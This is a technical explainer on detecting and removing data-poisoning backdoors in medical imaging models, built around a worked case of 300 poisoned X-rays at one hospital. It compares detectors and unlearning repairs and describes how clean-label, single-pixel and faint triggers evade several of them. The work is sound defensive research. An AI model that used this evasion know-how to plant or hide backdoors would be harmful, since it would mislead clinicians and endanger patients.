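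Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. Jebreel and colleagues write that it inevitably makes models less useful and takes much more computation. Knolle and colleagues cite recent studies in which strong privacy guarantees caused only a minimal loss, but they also say that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Both views can be right, because noise matters less when a batch contains more records, so a large dataset can keep the average loss small. Shortening gradients, however, mainly affects unusual records, which a model may need to recognise a rare disease. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for rare conditions and small patient groups. According to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, few hospitals or clinics use differential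 privacy.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Knolle and colleagues protected individual images and ECGs, and attacks became less successful as ε decreased. At ε = 1, however, some patients were more exposed than the single-record guarantee allows, because they had contributed several records. The researchers conclude that full protection has to cover all of a patient's records together.

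### Why the guarantee is empty for 300 poisoned images

Differential privacy limits the effect of each training record, whether poisoned or genuine. This limit weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows, so differential privacy is a poor defence against attacks that use many of them.

Suppose that an attacker replaces k records. The developer can imagine making the replacements one at a time, and each one can multiply the probability of a given result by at most e^ε. After k replacements, a pure guarantee therefore becomes

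P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(k·ε) · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Let S be the set of models with a working backdoor, and suppose that training on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one. At ε = 1, a single poisoned record can raise this chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With 14 poisoned records, the limit is already above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The limit is also useless for the 300 images in the worked case, where the multiplier is e³⁰⁰, and for the 60 that an incomplete search would leave, where it is e⁶⁰. If δ is not 0, the δ term also grows with the number of poisoned records, k.

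To limit the combined effect of 300 records to a factor of e, the developer would need an ε of about 0.0033 for each record. That would take far more noise than protecting one record at ε = 1. The developer could instead treat all the data from one hospital as a single record, so that the guarantee covers all 300 poisoned images. But with only 20 hospitals, hiding the contribution of any one would take so much noise that the model might learn very little.

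Even if the guarantee is empty, shortening gradients and adding noise may still weaken the backdoor in practice. But the effects of 300 images that all push the model in the same direction can add up, while random noise partly cancels out. To find out whether the backdoor survives, the developer can use differential privacy to train the test model that has 300 poisoned images among 190,000, then measure the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean X-rays.

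## Detecting poisoning and tracing the records responsible

Unlearning can remove only the records that someone has listed, so the developer in the worked case needs a forget set. If the developer has seen a marked X-ray that the model misread, they can start by searching the training images for the same mark. That search can miss faint or cropped copies, and it is impossible if nobody has noticed the trigger. Researchers have therefore built detectors that search for poisoned records without needing a description of the trigger.

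### Outliers inside the network

The last layers of a network turn each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, that summarises the features behind the network's answer. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on removing backdoors from federated models, explains that poisoned images share the trigger, so their representations are more similar to one another than to those of clean images with the same label.

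Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to score training images. They train a network on the suspect data, take all images with one label and subtract the average representation r̄ from each. They then find the direction v along which the representations vary most, and give image i the score

τᵢ = [(rᵢ − r̄) · v]²

Finally, the method deletes the highest-scoring images in each class and retrains the model. The developer has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method deletes 1.5 times that many.

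The test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. As few as 250 poisoned images could make a model misclassify over 90% of test images that contained the trigger. Deleting the suspected images and retraining brought that rate to within 1% of a clean model's. The same calculation failed on raw pixels because ordinary differences between photographs hid the trigger.

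The method assumes that the clean and poisoned groups lie far apart. If a share f of the class is poisoned, and σ limits the standard deviation of each group in every direction, the proof requires the group averages to differ by at least

σ · √(6/f)

Suppose that 60,000 of the 200,000 X-rays in the worked case are labelled "no finding", 3,000 from each hospital. The 300 poisoned images make up 0.5% of that class, so the required distance is about 35σ. They make up 10% of the affected hospital's "no finding" images, which reduces the required distance to about 8σ. The method can work at shorter distances than the proof requires, but the lower requirement is a reason to search one hospital at a time. Another reason is that the direction of greatest variation in the combined data might just separate one hospital's scanners from another's.

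### Splitting each class in two

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the same kind of representation. They compress it to fewer dimensions and divide each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. The model labels both a clean X-ray of healthy lungs and a marked X-ray of diseased lungs as healthy, but for different reasons, so they should fall into different clusters. In tests on handwritten digits, road signs and film reviews, the method separated poisoned from legitimate data over 99% of the time.

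K-means returns two clusters even when a class is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether either is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three checks:

- **Size.** Clean classes tended to split about evenly, while poison formed a small cluster.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. A score above roughly 0.10 to 0.15 is suspicious.
- **Reclassification.** The developer retrains without one cluster and has the new model classify the removed images. If it puts most of them in another class, their labels are probably false.

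A person can also look at the average of all images in a cluster, where a mark that always appears in the same corner would stand out.

The first two checks assume that poisoned images are the minority, and clean data can fail them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found many clean sets of images with higher silhouette scores than sets that contained backdoor images. If only 0.5% of a class is poisoned, k-means might also split the class by a more common difference, such as portable versus standing X-rays.

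### Both methods on chest X-rays

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* tested the two methods separately and together on tiny pneumonia X-rays and on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a bright square of 3 by 3 pixels. The study converted each spectral score to a rank within its class, from 0 to 1, and gave an image a flag of 1 if its cluster made up at most 35% of its class. The combined score averages the rank and the flag. AUROC here measures how well a score separates poisoned images from clean ones, and all figures are averages of five runs.

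| Images | Poisoned share | Attack success rate | Spectral AUROC | Poison flagged by clustering | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia X-rays | 1% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 5% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 10% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
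| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, combining spectral scores with clustering beat spectral scores alone, but the study did not establish that it beats clustering alone. In one run, clustering found all 235 poisoned images without a false alarm. Requiring both methods to agree reduced the share found to 61.7%.

The falling spectral figures for the X-rays understate how well the method ranks images within the poisoned class. In the 10% test, 28% of that class is poisoned, so even a perfect ranking places some poisoned images at only 0.72, below many clean images at the top of the other class. Perfect rankings within the poisoned class would give about 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900, almost exactly the reported values.

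Clustering and the spectral method did fail on CIFAR-10 at 10%, where the attack added 5,000 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, making clean and poisoned images equally common. Clustering flagged nothing, probably because neither cluster fell below the 35% limit. The study does not explain the spectral failure, but it may have happened because the score measures distance from the class average, which lies midway between the two groups when they are the same size. Tran and colleagues' proof applies only when less than half of the class is poisoned. In a rare diagnosis with few genuine examples, a few hundred poisoned images could make up half the class.

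Clustering raised no false alarms on unpoisoned X-rays. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the data in two of the five runs and none in the others. The cause of these false alarms is unknown. The study is a single author's preprint and tested only one simple trigger.

### Poisoned images that match their labels

Both detectors work best when the label contradicts the image. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images looked like ordinary members of their class. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The researchers told the spectral method which class contained the poison and let it flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most of the pairs of classes they tested, and almost half in the best case.

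Subtle triggers can also defeat clustering. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a trigger that changes a single pixel. Tran and colleagues' experiments included single-pixel triggers, so the two methods don't always fail on the same attacks.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested activation clustering against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. It lowered the success rate of one from 91% to 4%, but left the other three almost unchanged at 89% to 94%. Human inspection is not an easy substitute, since 48 professional annotators in a study cited by Han and colleagues missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose labels had not been changed. A radiologist would have a better chance of spotting the poisoned images in the worked case, where the labels are wrong.

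### Reconstructing the trigger

Another approach starts from the finished model and a set of clean images. For each label k, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to almost any image. If m marks where the patch goes and a is its content, the program minimises

average of L[(1 − m) · x + m · a, k] + λ · |m|

Here L is the loss when the label is k, |m| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the program penalizes large patches. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may contain a backdoor. The developer can then search the training images for the patch.

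This assumes a small, fixed trigger that works on any image. A faint pattern across the whole X-ray could escape detection, and so could a trigger defined by the patient's demographic group. Comparing patch sizes is also less informative for a model with only two labels. Finding a patch doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data, since *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports such triggers in models with ordinary training.

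The clean images are another weak point. According to Han and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, a well-known method of this type, assumes access to 1,000 verified clean images. They also cite tests in which five defences that rely on a clean reference set all failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

### Starting from a few verified images

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, needs far fewer verified images but includes some that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. In the main tests there were 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate collection of photographs computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between each unverified image i and each verified image j. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

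Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ) · yⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ · sᵢⱼ)

where yⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and τ now sets how much the closest examples count. Suppose that τ is 10 and that an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisoned examples and 0.5 to all the clean ones. Its score is 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5 for removal.

Against three attacks that cause errors on one chosen CIFAR-10 image, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. Against the four clean-label backdoors, it lowered attack success from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%. On a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images.

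The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when the examples came from every class, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. Han and colleagues warn that SAGE may do worse on medical images, and that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike.

In the worked case, a radiologist could find the first poisoned examples by rereading X-rays labelled "no finding". At the affected hospital, one in ten of these is poisoned, so 20 images would contain two on average. If the radiologist didn't know which hospital was affected, they would have to read about 400 to find the same number.

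### How many flags are right

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

| | Images | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Clean | 199,700 | 1,997 | 197,703 |

Only 270 of the 2,267 flags are correct, about 12%, because clean images far outnumber poisoned ones. The developer could still delete every flagged image and lose just 1% of the clean data, far less than by removing all of the hospital's images. Low precision matters more if someone uses a flag to accuse a colleague or discard a rare case. The 30 poisoned images the detector missed would stay in the retain set.

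Even when individual flags are unreliable, counting them by hospital can reveal the source of the poisoned images. If false alarms are spread evenly, each clean hospital has about 100 flagged images and the affected hospital has about 367. An unusual scanner could also cause extra flags, so a radiologist should check a sample before anyone concludes that a hospital's images were poisoned.

### Screening the model's answers

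*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening of a language model's training text as impractical and prohibitively expensive. Alber and colleagues, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, instead check what the model writes. GPT-4 breaks each passage into statements of the form "drug, may treat, disease". A second program matches the terms to a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between 21,706 medical concepts, and flags any statement the graph doesn't contain. It handles negations separately, so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as true.

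The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · 0.803 · 0.919 / (0.803 + 0.919) = 85.7%

These figures depend on how common harmful passages are. Together with the reported accuracy of 78.1%, they imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the screen flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, about one in nine flagged answers would actually be harmful. The screen would also flag a new treatment that is not yet in the graph.

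The screen can stop a harmful answer from reaching a patient, but it doesn't identify the training records that caused the answer. At best, the developer learns which topic to search for in the training data.

Abtahi and colleagues propose using a framework called MEDLEY to detect poisoning by running models from different vendors, or successive versions of one model, side by side. Staff would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then investigate changes, such as a sudden rise in disagreement for one patient group. Some disagreement is normal, since expert radiologists differ on about 3% to 5% of cases. The method could miss poisoning if the models were trained on the same poisoned data, because they could agree on the wrong answer. Nobody has validated MEDLEY for detecting poisoning, and Abtahi and colleagues say that its computing costs and clinical feasibility are still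 unassessed.

### From a wrong answer back to the data

Once a developer has a harmful prediction, influence estimates can rank the training records by how much they contributed to it. The exact test would be to retrain without each record in turn, which would take 200,000 training runs in the worked case. A cheaper estimate uses gradients. A training step on record i changes the parameters by −η · gᵢ, so it changes the loss on the misread X-ray by about

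−η · (g* · gᵢ)

where g* is the gradient of the loss on that X-ray with its true diagnosis. Adding up this quantity over copies of the model saved during training estimates the record's total influence. Records with large positive totals made the error worse.

In the simple model with one weight v for the mark, tracing the poisoned records depends on which X-ray the developer starts from. The gradient for v is p on a poisoned image and p − 1 on a marked X-ray of diseased lungs, so each training step on a poisoned image raises the loss on the marked X-ray by η · p · (1 − p). If the developer started from an unmarked X-ray, its gradient for v would be 0 and the poisoned records would not stand out. This is why Tran and colleagues write that influence functions do not directly apply to backdoors. Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that score records by their effect on accuracy,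 because the developer usually has no inputs with the trigger.

Even with a marked X-ray, removing one record at a time can mislead, because the model still learns the same rule from the other 299 poisoned images. In poison forensics, the developer therefore also leaves out groups of records, retrains and checks whether the model still misreads the marked X-ray. If all the poison came from one hospital, the developer could train on ten hospitals, see whether the backdoor appears, and keep splitting whichever half contains the poison, which would take at most five runs. The method is less reliable within a hospital, because splitting 300 poisoned images might leave too few in either half to create a backdoor.

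### Records of where data came from

These searches are much easier with provenance records, which show where each image and label came from and who changed them. If the records narrow the search to one hospital, the same detector still finds 270 poisoned images but wrongly flags only 97 of the 9,700 clean ones, so about 74% of its flags are right. Upload dates, scanner numbers and staff accounts could narrow the search further. Provenance does not help the detector find the 30 poisoned images it misses, and an insider might have used a colleague's account.

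Abtahi and colleagues note that hospital archives often lack such tracking and current federated health care projects do not carry out the forensic analysis needed to find a compromised member.

### Privacy law and searches across patients

Some poisoning can be detected only by comparing many patients' records. In Abtahi and colleagues' AI scribe scenario, 200 to 500 recruited people give scripted medical histories over 12 to 18 months. Each visit is genuine and the billing is accurate, so no single record looks wrong. To detect the attack, the hospital would have to compare histories between patients. Privacy law restricts such comparisons, and the hospital might not have the evidence to justify one until after it had made it.

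Abtahi and colleagues cite HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which limits how hospitals use identifiable records. They also cite the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives health data special protection, limits its use for new purposes and restricts automated decisions with significant effects on people. Laws against discrimination also make it risky to treat certain patients as suspicious.

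However, both laws allow exceptions. HIPAA permits hospitals to use data for their operations or for research, under conditions that can include ethics approval, de-identification and data-use agreements. Abtahi and colleagues interpret both laws as also permitting processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests, though their interpretation is not legal advice. They conclude that hospitals face "operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers", though many avoid large searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

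The argument is weaker for the worked case. The developer already holds the X-rays for training, and the detectors do not need patients' names. Leaving a suspicious image out of training also does not deny anyone care, so it seems less likely to count as a decision that significantly affects the patient. Each hospital could run the detector on its own images and share only the number of flags. These counts would reveal an excess at one hospital, but not an attack that spread a few poisoned images across all 20.

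## Choosing a way to remove the poisoned records' influence

A developer who has a list of suspected records can try to remove their influence in several ways. These methods differ in how sure the developer can be that the influence is gone, what resources they require, and what the developer must prepare before training. Other methods need no list because they make the model ignore the trigger instead.

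### Rolling back to an earlier version

The quickest repair is to restore an earlier version of the model. A version that finished training before the poisoned images arrived never learned from them, so restoring it removes their influence completely. Porter and colleagues list what a hospital needs for such changes: a register of models, stored versions of models and datasets, records of where data came from, and audit logs that nobody can overwrite.

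It is hard to know which version is clean. Suppose the developer in the worked case retrains every few months, and the earliest of the 240 poisoned images the search found dates from May. Some of the 60 images it missed may be older, so the April version could still be poisoned. The developer should therefore copy the mark onto X-rays of diseased lungs and check that the April version still finds the disease.

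A rollback also discards everything the model has learned since the restored version was saved, such as how to read images from a new scanner. In a federated project, the server has to return to its state before the affected hospital joined, and the other hospitals have to repeat the later training rounds. If the poisoned images were in the first training set, no clean version exists, and radiologists have to work without the model until the developer repairs it.

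### Retraining from scratch

Full retraining on the retain set gives the strongest assurance that the listed records no longer influence the model. It needs no special preparation beyond keeping the training data and procedure. The developer must start from the original network, because continuing from the poisoned model's parameters would carry over any influence the poisoned records had on them.

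Full retraining can be too expensive for very large models, but an X-ray classifier is much smaller. Five passes through the 200,000 images in the worked case take about 31,000 steps, and the developer has already completed one such run. Porter and colleagues recommend full retraining as the default for small models, and for high-risk models whenever the number of deletions and the demands of the service allow it.

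Even a clean model can have an attack success rate above zero. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, retrained a classifier of everyday photographs on clean data only and tested it on images with four kinds of trigger. The success rate was below 1% for three of them but 7% for a trigger that slightly warps the whole image, presumably because warping causes a few errors in any model. A developer should therefore compare a repaired model's success rate with that of a model trained only on clean data, not with zero.

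### Training in shards

Sharded training reduces the computation needed for later retraining, if the developer plans for it from the start. Bourtoule and colleagues' SISA method (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. It classifies each new image by a vote among the models. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, so the removal is exact.

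Slicing saves further work within a shard. The program adds the shard's data one slice at a time and stores the parameters before each addition. To remove a record in slice 30, the program goes back to the parameters stored before that slice and continues training without the record. Slicing requires a model that trains in small steps, but *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* notes that sharding without slices works for any model, including decision trees. A hospital could therefore use sharding alone for a risk model built on health records.

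Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Data | Records deleted | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |
| A smaller ImageNet collection | 4 | 8.01 times | 16.7 points |

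The losses on ImageNet were heavy because each model learned a hard task from only a twentieth of the data. Starting from a network already trained on other images reduced the loss to about two points. Most developers of X-ray models start that way, but the experiment did not include medical images.

How much sharding helps depends on where the poisoned records are. If the developer assigns records to S shards at random and later deletes k of them, the expected number of shards that need no retraining is

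S · (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

If ten poisoned records are scattered across 20 shards, about 12 shards contain none of them. With 60 records, only about one shard contains none, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at roughly three deletions per shard. With the 300 poisoned images of the worked case, the probability that a given shard contains none is 0.95³⁰⁰, about 2 in 10 million, so the developer has to retrain all 20. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous deletions in several shards among the method's limitations.

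Dividing the shards into slices would not make the plan work either. Each random shard would hold about 15 poisoned images, and the earliest would on average fall in about the third of 50 slices. Nearly all of the shard's training comes after that point and would have to be repeated.

If each hospital is its own shard instead, all 300 poisoned images are in one shard of 10,000, and the developer can switch off that shard's model immediately. This removes the influence of the 60 missed images as well as the 240 known ones without any retraining, because the other 19 models never trained on the affected hospital's images. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) similarly uses structured subsets so that removing a whole class does not require retraining the whole model.

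Sharding by hospital also weakens the backdoor before anyone discovers it. If 19 models give a marked X-ray an 88% probability of disease and the poisoned one gives it 0%, the average is still about 84%. But each model learns from only one hospital's patients and scanners, and may do badly on X-rays from other hospitals. Nobody has measured this loss of accuracy for the worked case, so the developer would have to measure it before choosing the design.

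According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the exact guarantee holds only if people choose what to delete without studying the trained model. A search for poisoned records breaks this condition when it uses the model's own representations. This could matter for a privacy request, because the choice of deletions may carry information from the deleted records into the result, but it matters little for a repair, where harmless traces of those records are acceptable.

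### Certified removal

Certified removal changes the parameters directly and proves a limit on the remaining difference. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define it by comparing two models, one trained on a record that the developer then removes and one trained without that record. For every set S of possible models, the guarantee is

e^(−ε) ≤ P[model after removal ∈ S] / P[model trained without the record ∈ S] ≤ e^ε

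A small ε means that nobody can reliably tell which of the two procedures produced a given model.

The removal itself is a single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where training would have ended without the record:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹ · Δ

Here w* is the set of trained parameters, Δ is the removed record's contribution to the gradient at w*, and H is a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the gradient of the remaining records changes with the parameters.

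A model with one parameter shows why this works. Suppose the model estimates a patient's usual blood pressure as the value with the smallest total squared error over the five readings 118, 120, 120, 122 and 170. That value is their mean, 130. To remove the reading of 170, the Newton step adds (130 − 170)/4 = −10, which gives 120, the mean of the other four readings. The step is exact for any linear model trained with squared-error loss, because the curvature of that loss does not depend on the parameter values.

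In logistic regression the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the step lands slightly off target. Guo and colleagues measure the error by the gradient that remains at w⁻, which would be zero after perfect retraining. If no record's list of values is longer than 1, the length of this residual is at most

1 / [λ² · (n − 1)]

where n is the number of training records and λ sets how strongly training penalises large weights. With 200,000 records and λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.05. With λ = 0.001, it is 5. Guo and colleagues also give a tighter limit that the developer can compute from the actual data.

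Even a small residual can reveal that a removed patient was in the training data. Suppose a risk model has a weight for a rare diagnosis code, and only one patient has that code. Training without that patient would leave the weight at zero, so any nonzero value reveals that the patient was there. To hide such traces, the developer adds a random term b · w to the loss before training. This adds noise to each weight, and the noise must be larger when the residual is larger or ε is smaller. A developer who trained without the noise cannot add the certificate afterwards.

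Each deletion can add to the residual that the noise has to hide. Guo and colleagues show that when records are removed one at a time, the worst-case residual grows in proportion to the number removed, so 300 removals multiply it by 300. Removing all 300 in a single step can be worse, because the error depends on the square of the step's length. If 300 poisoned images all shift the model's parameters in the same direction, the step is 300 times as long as for one image, and the worst-case residual is about 90,000 times as large. Once the residual exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer has to retrain. An attacker may try to force this through carefully chosen deletion requests.

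The method is mostly limited to simpler models for two reasons. First, the proof requires a loss with a single lowest point, which logistic regression with a penalty has but a deep network does not. Second, the table H gets very large because it has one entry for every pair of parameters. It has a million entries for a risk model with 1,000 inputs, and 100 trillion, or about 400 terabytes, for a network with 10 million parameters. Porter and colleagues describe certified unlearning for the deep networks common in imaging as largely experimental.

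The developer can partly avoid this problem by keeping a vendor's network fixed and training only a final linear layer on the hospitals' X-rays. The poisoned images then affect only that layer, and the developer can certify their removal from it. The model may be less accurate than one whose parameters were all adapted to X-rays.

### Approximate updates

Many developers have a deep network that they trained without shards or added noise. If retraining is too expensive, they can try an approximate method, which isn't guaranteed to remove the poisoned records' influence. In independent tests, several of these methods left poisoning in place.

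The earlier model with a single weight v for the mark helps explain how the removal methods work. In that model, 300 exposures to poisoned images lowered v from 0 to about −3.1.

Gradient ascent reverses training on the forget set. Each step moves the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on the poisoned images:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · g(wₜ, forget set)

After about 300 such steps, v is back at 0 and the backdoor is gone. But the loss on the poisoned images has no maximum, so the process has no built-in stopping point. After 600 steps, v is about 5.9 and the mark still controls the model's answer, but in the opposite direction, so a marked X-ray of healthy lungs gets a 95% probability of disease.

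When there are more than two labels, lowering the probability of the attacker's label raises the probabilities of the others, and another wrong label may take its place. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) calls this trigger shifting. The usual attack success rate misses these errors because it counts only those towards the attacker's original label.

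Continued training on the retain set relies on the network forgetting what it is no longer trained on. In the simple model, this has no effect on the backdoor, since the gradient for v is zero on every unmarked image. In a real network, other updates disturb the backdoor, but often slowly. Porter and colleagues cite a collaborative project on prostate scans in which a model that had undergone simple fine-tuning kept much of its performance on the data it was meant to forget, whereas full retraining reduced that performance substantially. If the retain set still contains 60 poisoned images, continued training also reinforces the backdoor.

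SCRUB combines the two aims by keeping the original model as a fixed teacher and training a copy, the student, to disagree with the teacher on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the teacher's outputs on the retained data preserve what the model has learned. As a result, SCRUB reduces accuracy less than gradient ascent alone. However, the teacher still has the backdoor, so if the forget set is incomplete, the student learns to copy its wrong answers on the poisoned images that the search missed.

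Selective synaptic dampening needs no further training. It first estimates how much each parameter matters for a set of records, using the average squared gradient, here written I. If a parameter matters far more for the forget set than for the training data as a whole, the program shrinks it:

new weight = old weight · min(λ · I(all data) / I(forget set), 1)

λ controls how strongly the program shrinks the selected weights. In the simple model, only the 300 poisoned images produce a gradient for v, so v's importance over all 200,000 images is 0.15% of its importance on the forget set. With λ = 1, the program shrinks v to 0.15% of its original value and leaves the other weights unchanged.

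The ratio is the same if the developer lists only 240 of the poisoned images, or only 30. This helps explain why dampening worked in Goel and colleagues' experiment when they had revealed only a tenth of the altered photographs. A real network uses the same parameters for the trigger and for ordinary features, so shrinking them damages both. This helps explain why accuracy fell by nine percentage points.

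Dampening and SCRUB need the retain set, which a developer may no longer have if a contract required its return. Some methods use only the forget set. The simplest trains the model on each poisoned image with a random wrong label, but Zhou and colleagues point out that this distorts the model's predictions for all other labels. Their method, DELETE, takes the original model's probabilities for the image, sets the unwanted label's probability to zero and rescales the rest.

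Suppose a model must choose one label, and gives a poisoned X-ray 90% for "no finding", 6% for pneumonia, 3% for fluid around the lung and 1% for a nodule. The new targets would be 0%, 60%, 30% and 10%. This works well if the model's second-ranked label is correct. A true label from a radiologist who rereads the image is even better.

### Repairs that target the trigger

A developer who knows the trigger, or can reconstruct it, does not need a complete list of poisoned records. The developer can add the trigger to clean images and use those to correct the model. However, the poisoned records stay in the archive, so training on the same data again could reintroduce the backdoor.

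Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, start by making the backdoor stronger. They fine-tune the poisoned model on images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, record how the parameters change, and then move the original parameters the opposite way:

repaired = poisoned − α · (strengthened − poisoned)

The developer chooses α by testing on a small set of images. In the simple model, the extra training changes only v, so a large enough α returns v to 0. The method works on a real network only if the backdoor occupies its own direction among the parameters, separate from those that determine how the network handles clean images. Abdelraheem and colleagues found evidence of this separation in CLIP, a general-purpose model that matches images with captions.

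Researchers planted backdoors in CLIP using 500,000 pairs of images and captions, then compared ways to repair the model. The triggers were a patch, a faint overlay, a slight warp and a patch designed to survive repairs of CLIP. The table gives results for the larger of two versions. The accuracy figures are for the model backdoored with the ordinary patch.

| Repair | Accuracy on clean images | Patch | Overlay | Warp | Designed patch |
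|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100% |
| CleanCLIP, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs | 69.0% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 73.6% |
| Gradient ascent, known trigger | 74.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear decomposition, known trigger | 74.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | 74.4% | 49.3% | 99.9% | 0% | No trigger found |
| Linear decomposition, reconstructed trigger | 74.3% | 15.3% | 1.2% | 0% | No trigger found |

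With a known trigger, 1,500 images were enough for both gradient ascent and linear decomposition to work. Gradient ascent was harder to control because accuracy often fell sharply after more than one or two passes. With a reconstructed trigger, linear decomposition did better, but the patch still worked 15.3% of the time on this version of CLIP. On the smaller version, linear decomposition reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% for three triggers but lowered accuracy by up to six points. Using more triggered images did not clearly help, so the quality of the reconstruction seems to matter more than the number of examples. None of the tests used medical images.

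Chapagain and colleagues avoid the problem of when to stop. Their method, trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning, takes a clean input, makes a copy with the trigger, and trains the model to treat the two alike. It minimises

L(clean) + λ₁ · (difference in outputs) + λ₂ · (difference in representations) + λ₃ · (change in parameters)

The λ values set the weight of each term. In the simple model, an X-ray gets the same output with and without the mark only when v is 0, so training has a definite end point and cannot overshoot the way gradient ascent does.

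Chapagain and colleagues tested the method on five language models that classified film reviews, news and social media posts, using three kinds of trigger and a 10% poisoning rate. They mainly measured how much the repaired model's accuracy on text containing a trigger differed from that of a model retrained on clean data. By their count, the method came closest to the retrained model in 30 of 45 settings.

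The choice of measure can change which method looks better. In a test on LLaMA-2 with film reviews, where the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, the gap was 0.36 points with the new method and 12.1 with the best alternative. Yet after the new method, the model still labelled 20% of negative reviews positive, as the attacker wanted, compared with 6% after the alternative. The alternative had probably reversed the trigger's effect, so that the model labelled positive reviews negative. The new method failed in another test, on Mistral with news articles, where the gap was 31.7 points and the attacker's label still appeared 69% of the time.

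The method learns what the trigger looks like from samples that a detector has flagged. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure the detector's accuracy, so it is unclear whether failures like this one came from the detector or the repair.

Yu's method, InstantForget, leaves every parameter unchanged. It checks each new image while the model is in use. The program takes the image's representation h and measures how unusual it is:

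s(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the clean images' representations and Σ describes how those representations vary. Yu set the threshold so that about 10% of clean images exceed it. When an image exceeds the threshold, the program replaces its representation with the average for clean images outside the attacker's class. The developer therefore must know which label the attacker chose, but not what the trigger looks like.

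On everyday photographs, this lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.1% and accuracy from 95.4% to 89.2%. Four established repairs that change the parameters left attack success rates of 33% to 57% but kept accuracy above 92%. Yu also tested two collections of medical images.

| Images | Trigger | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on the attacker's class | Clean images flagged |
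|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | Patch | 0% | 86.9% | 79.2% | 8.3% |
| Brain MRI | Overlay | 0% | 86.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | Patch | 0% | 88.2% | 74.3% | 9.5% |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | Overlay | 0% | 87.6% | 79.5% | 9.8% |

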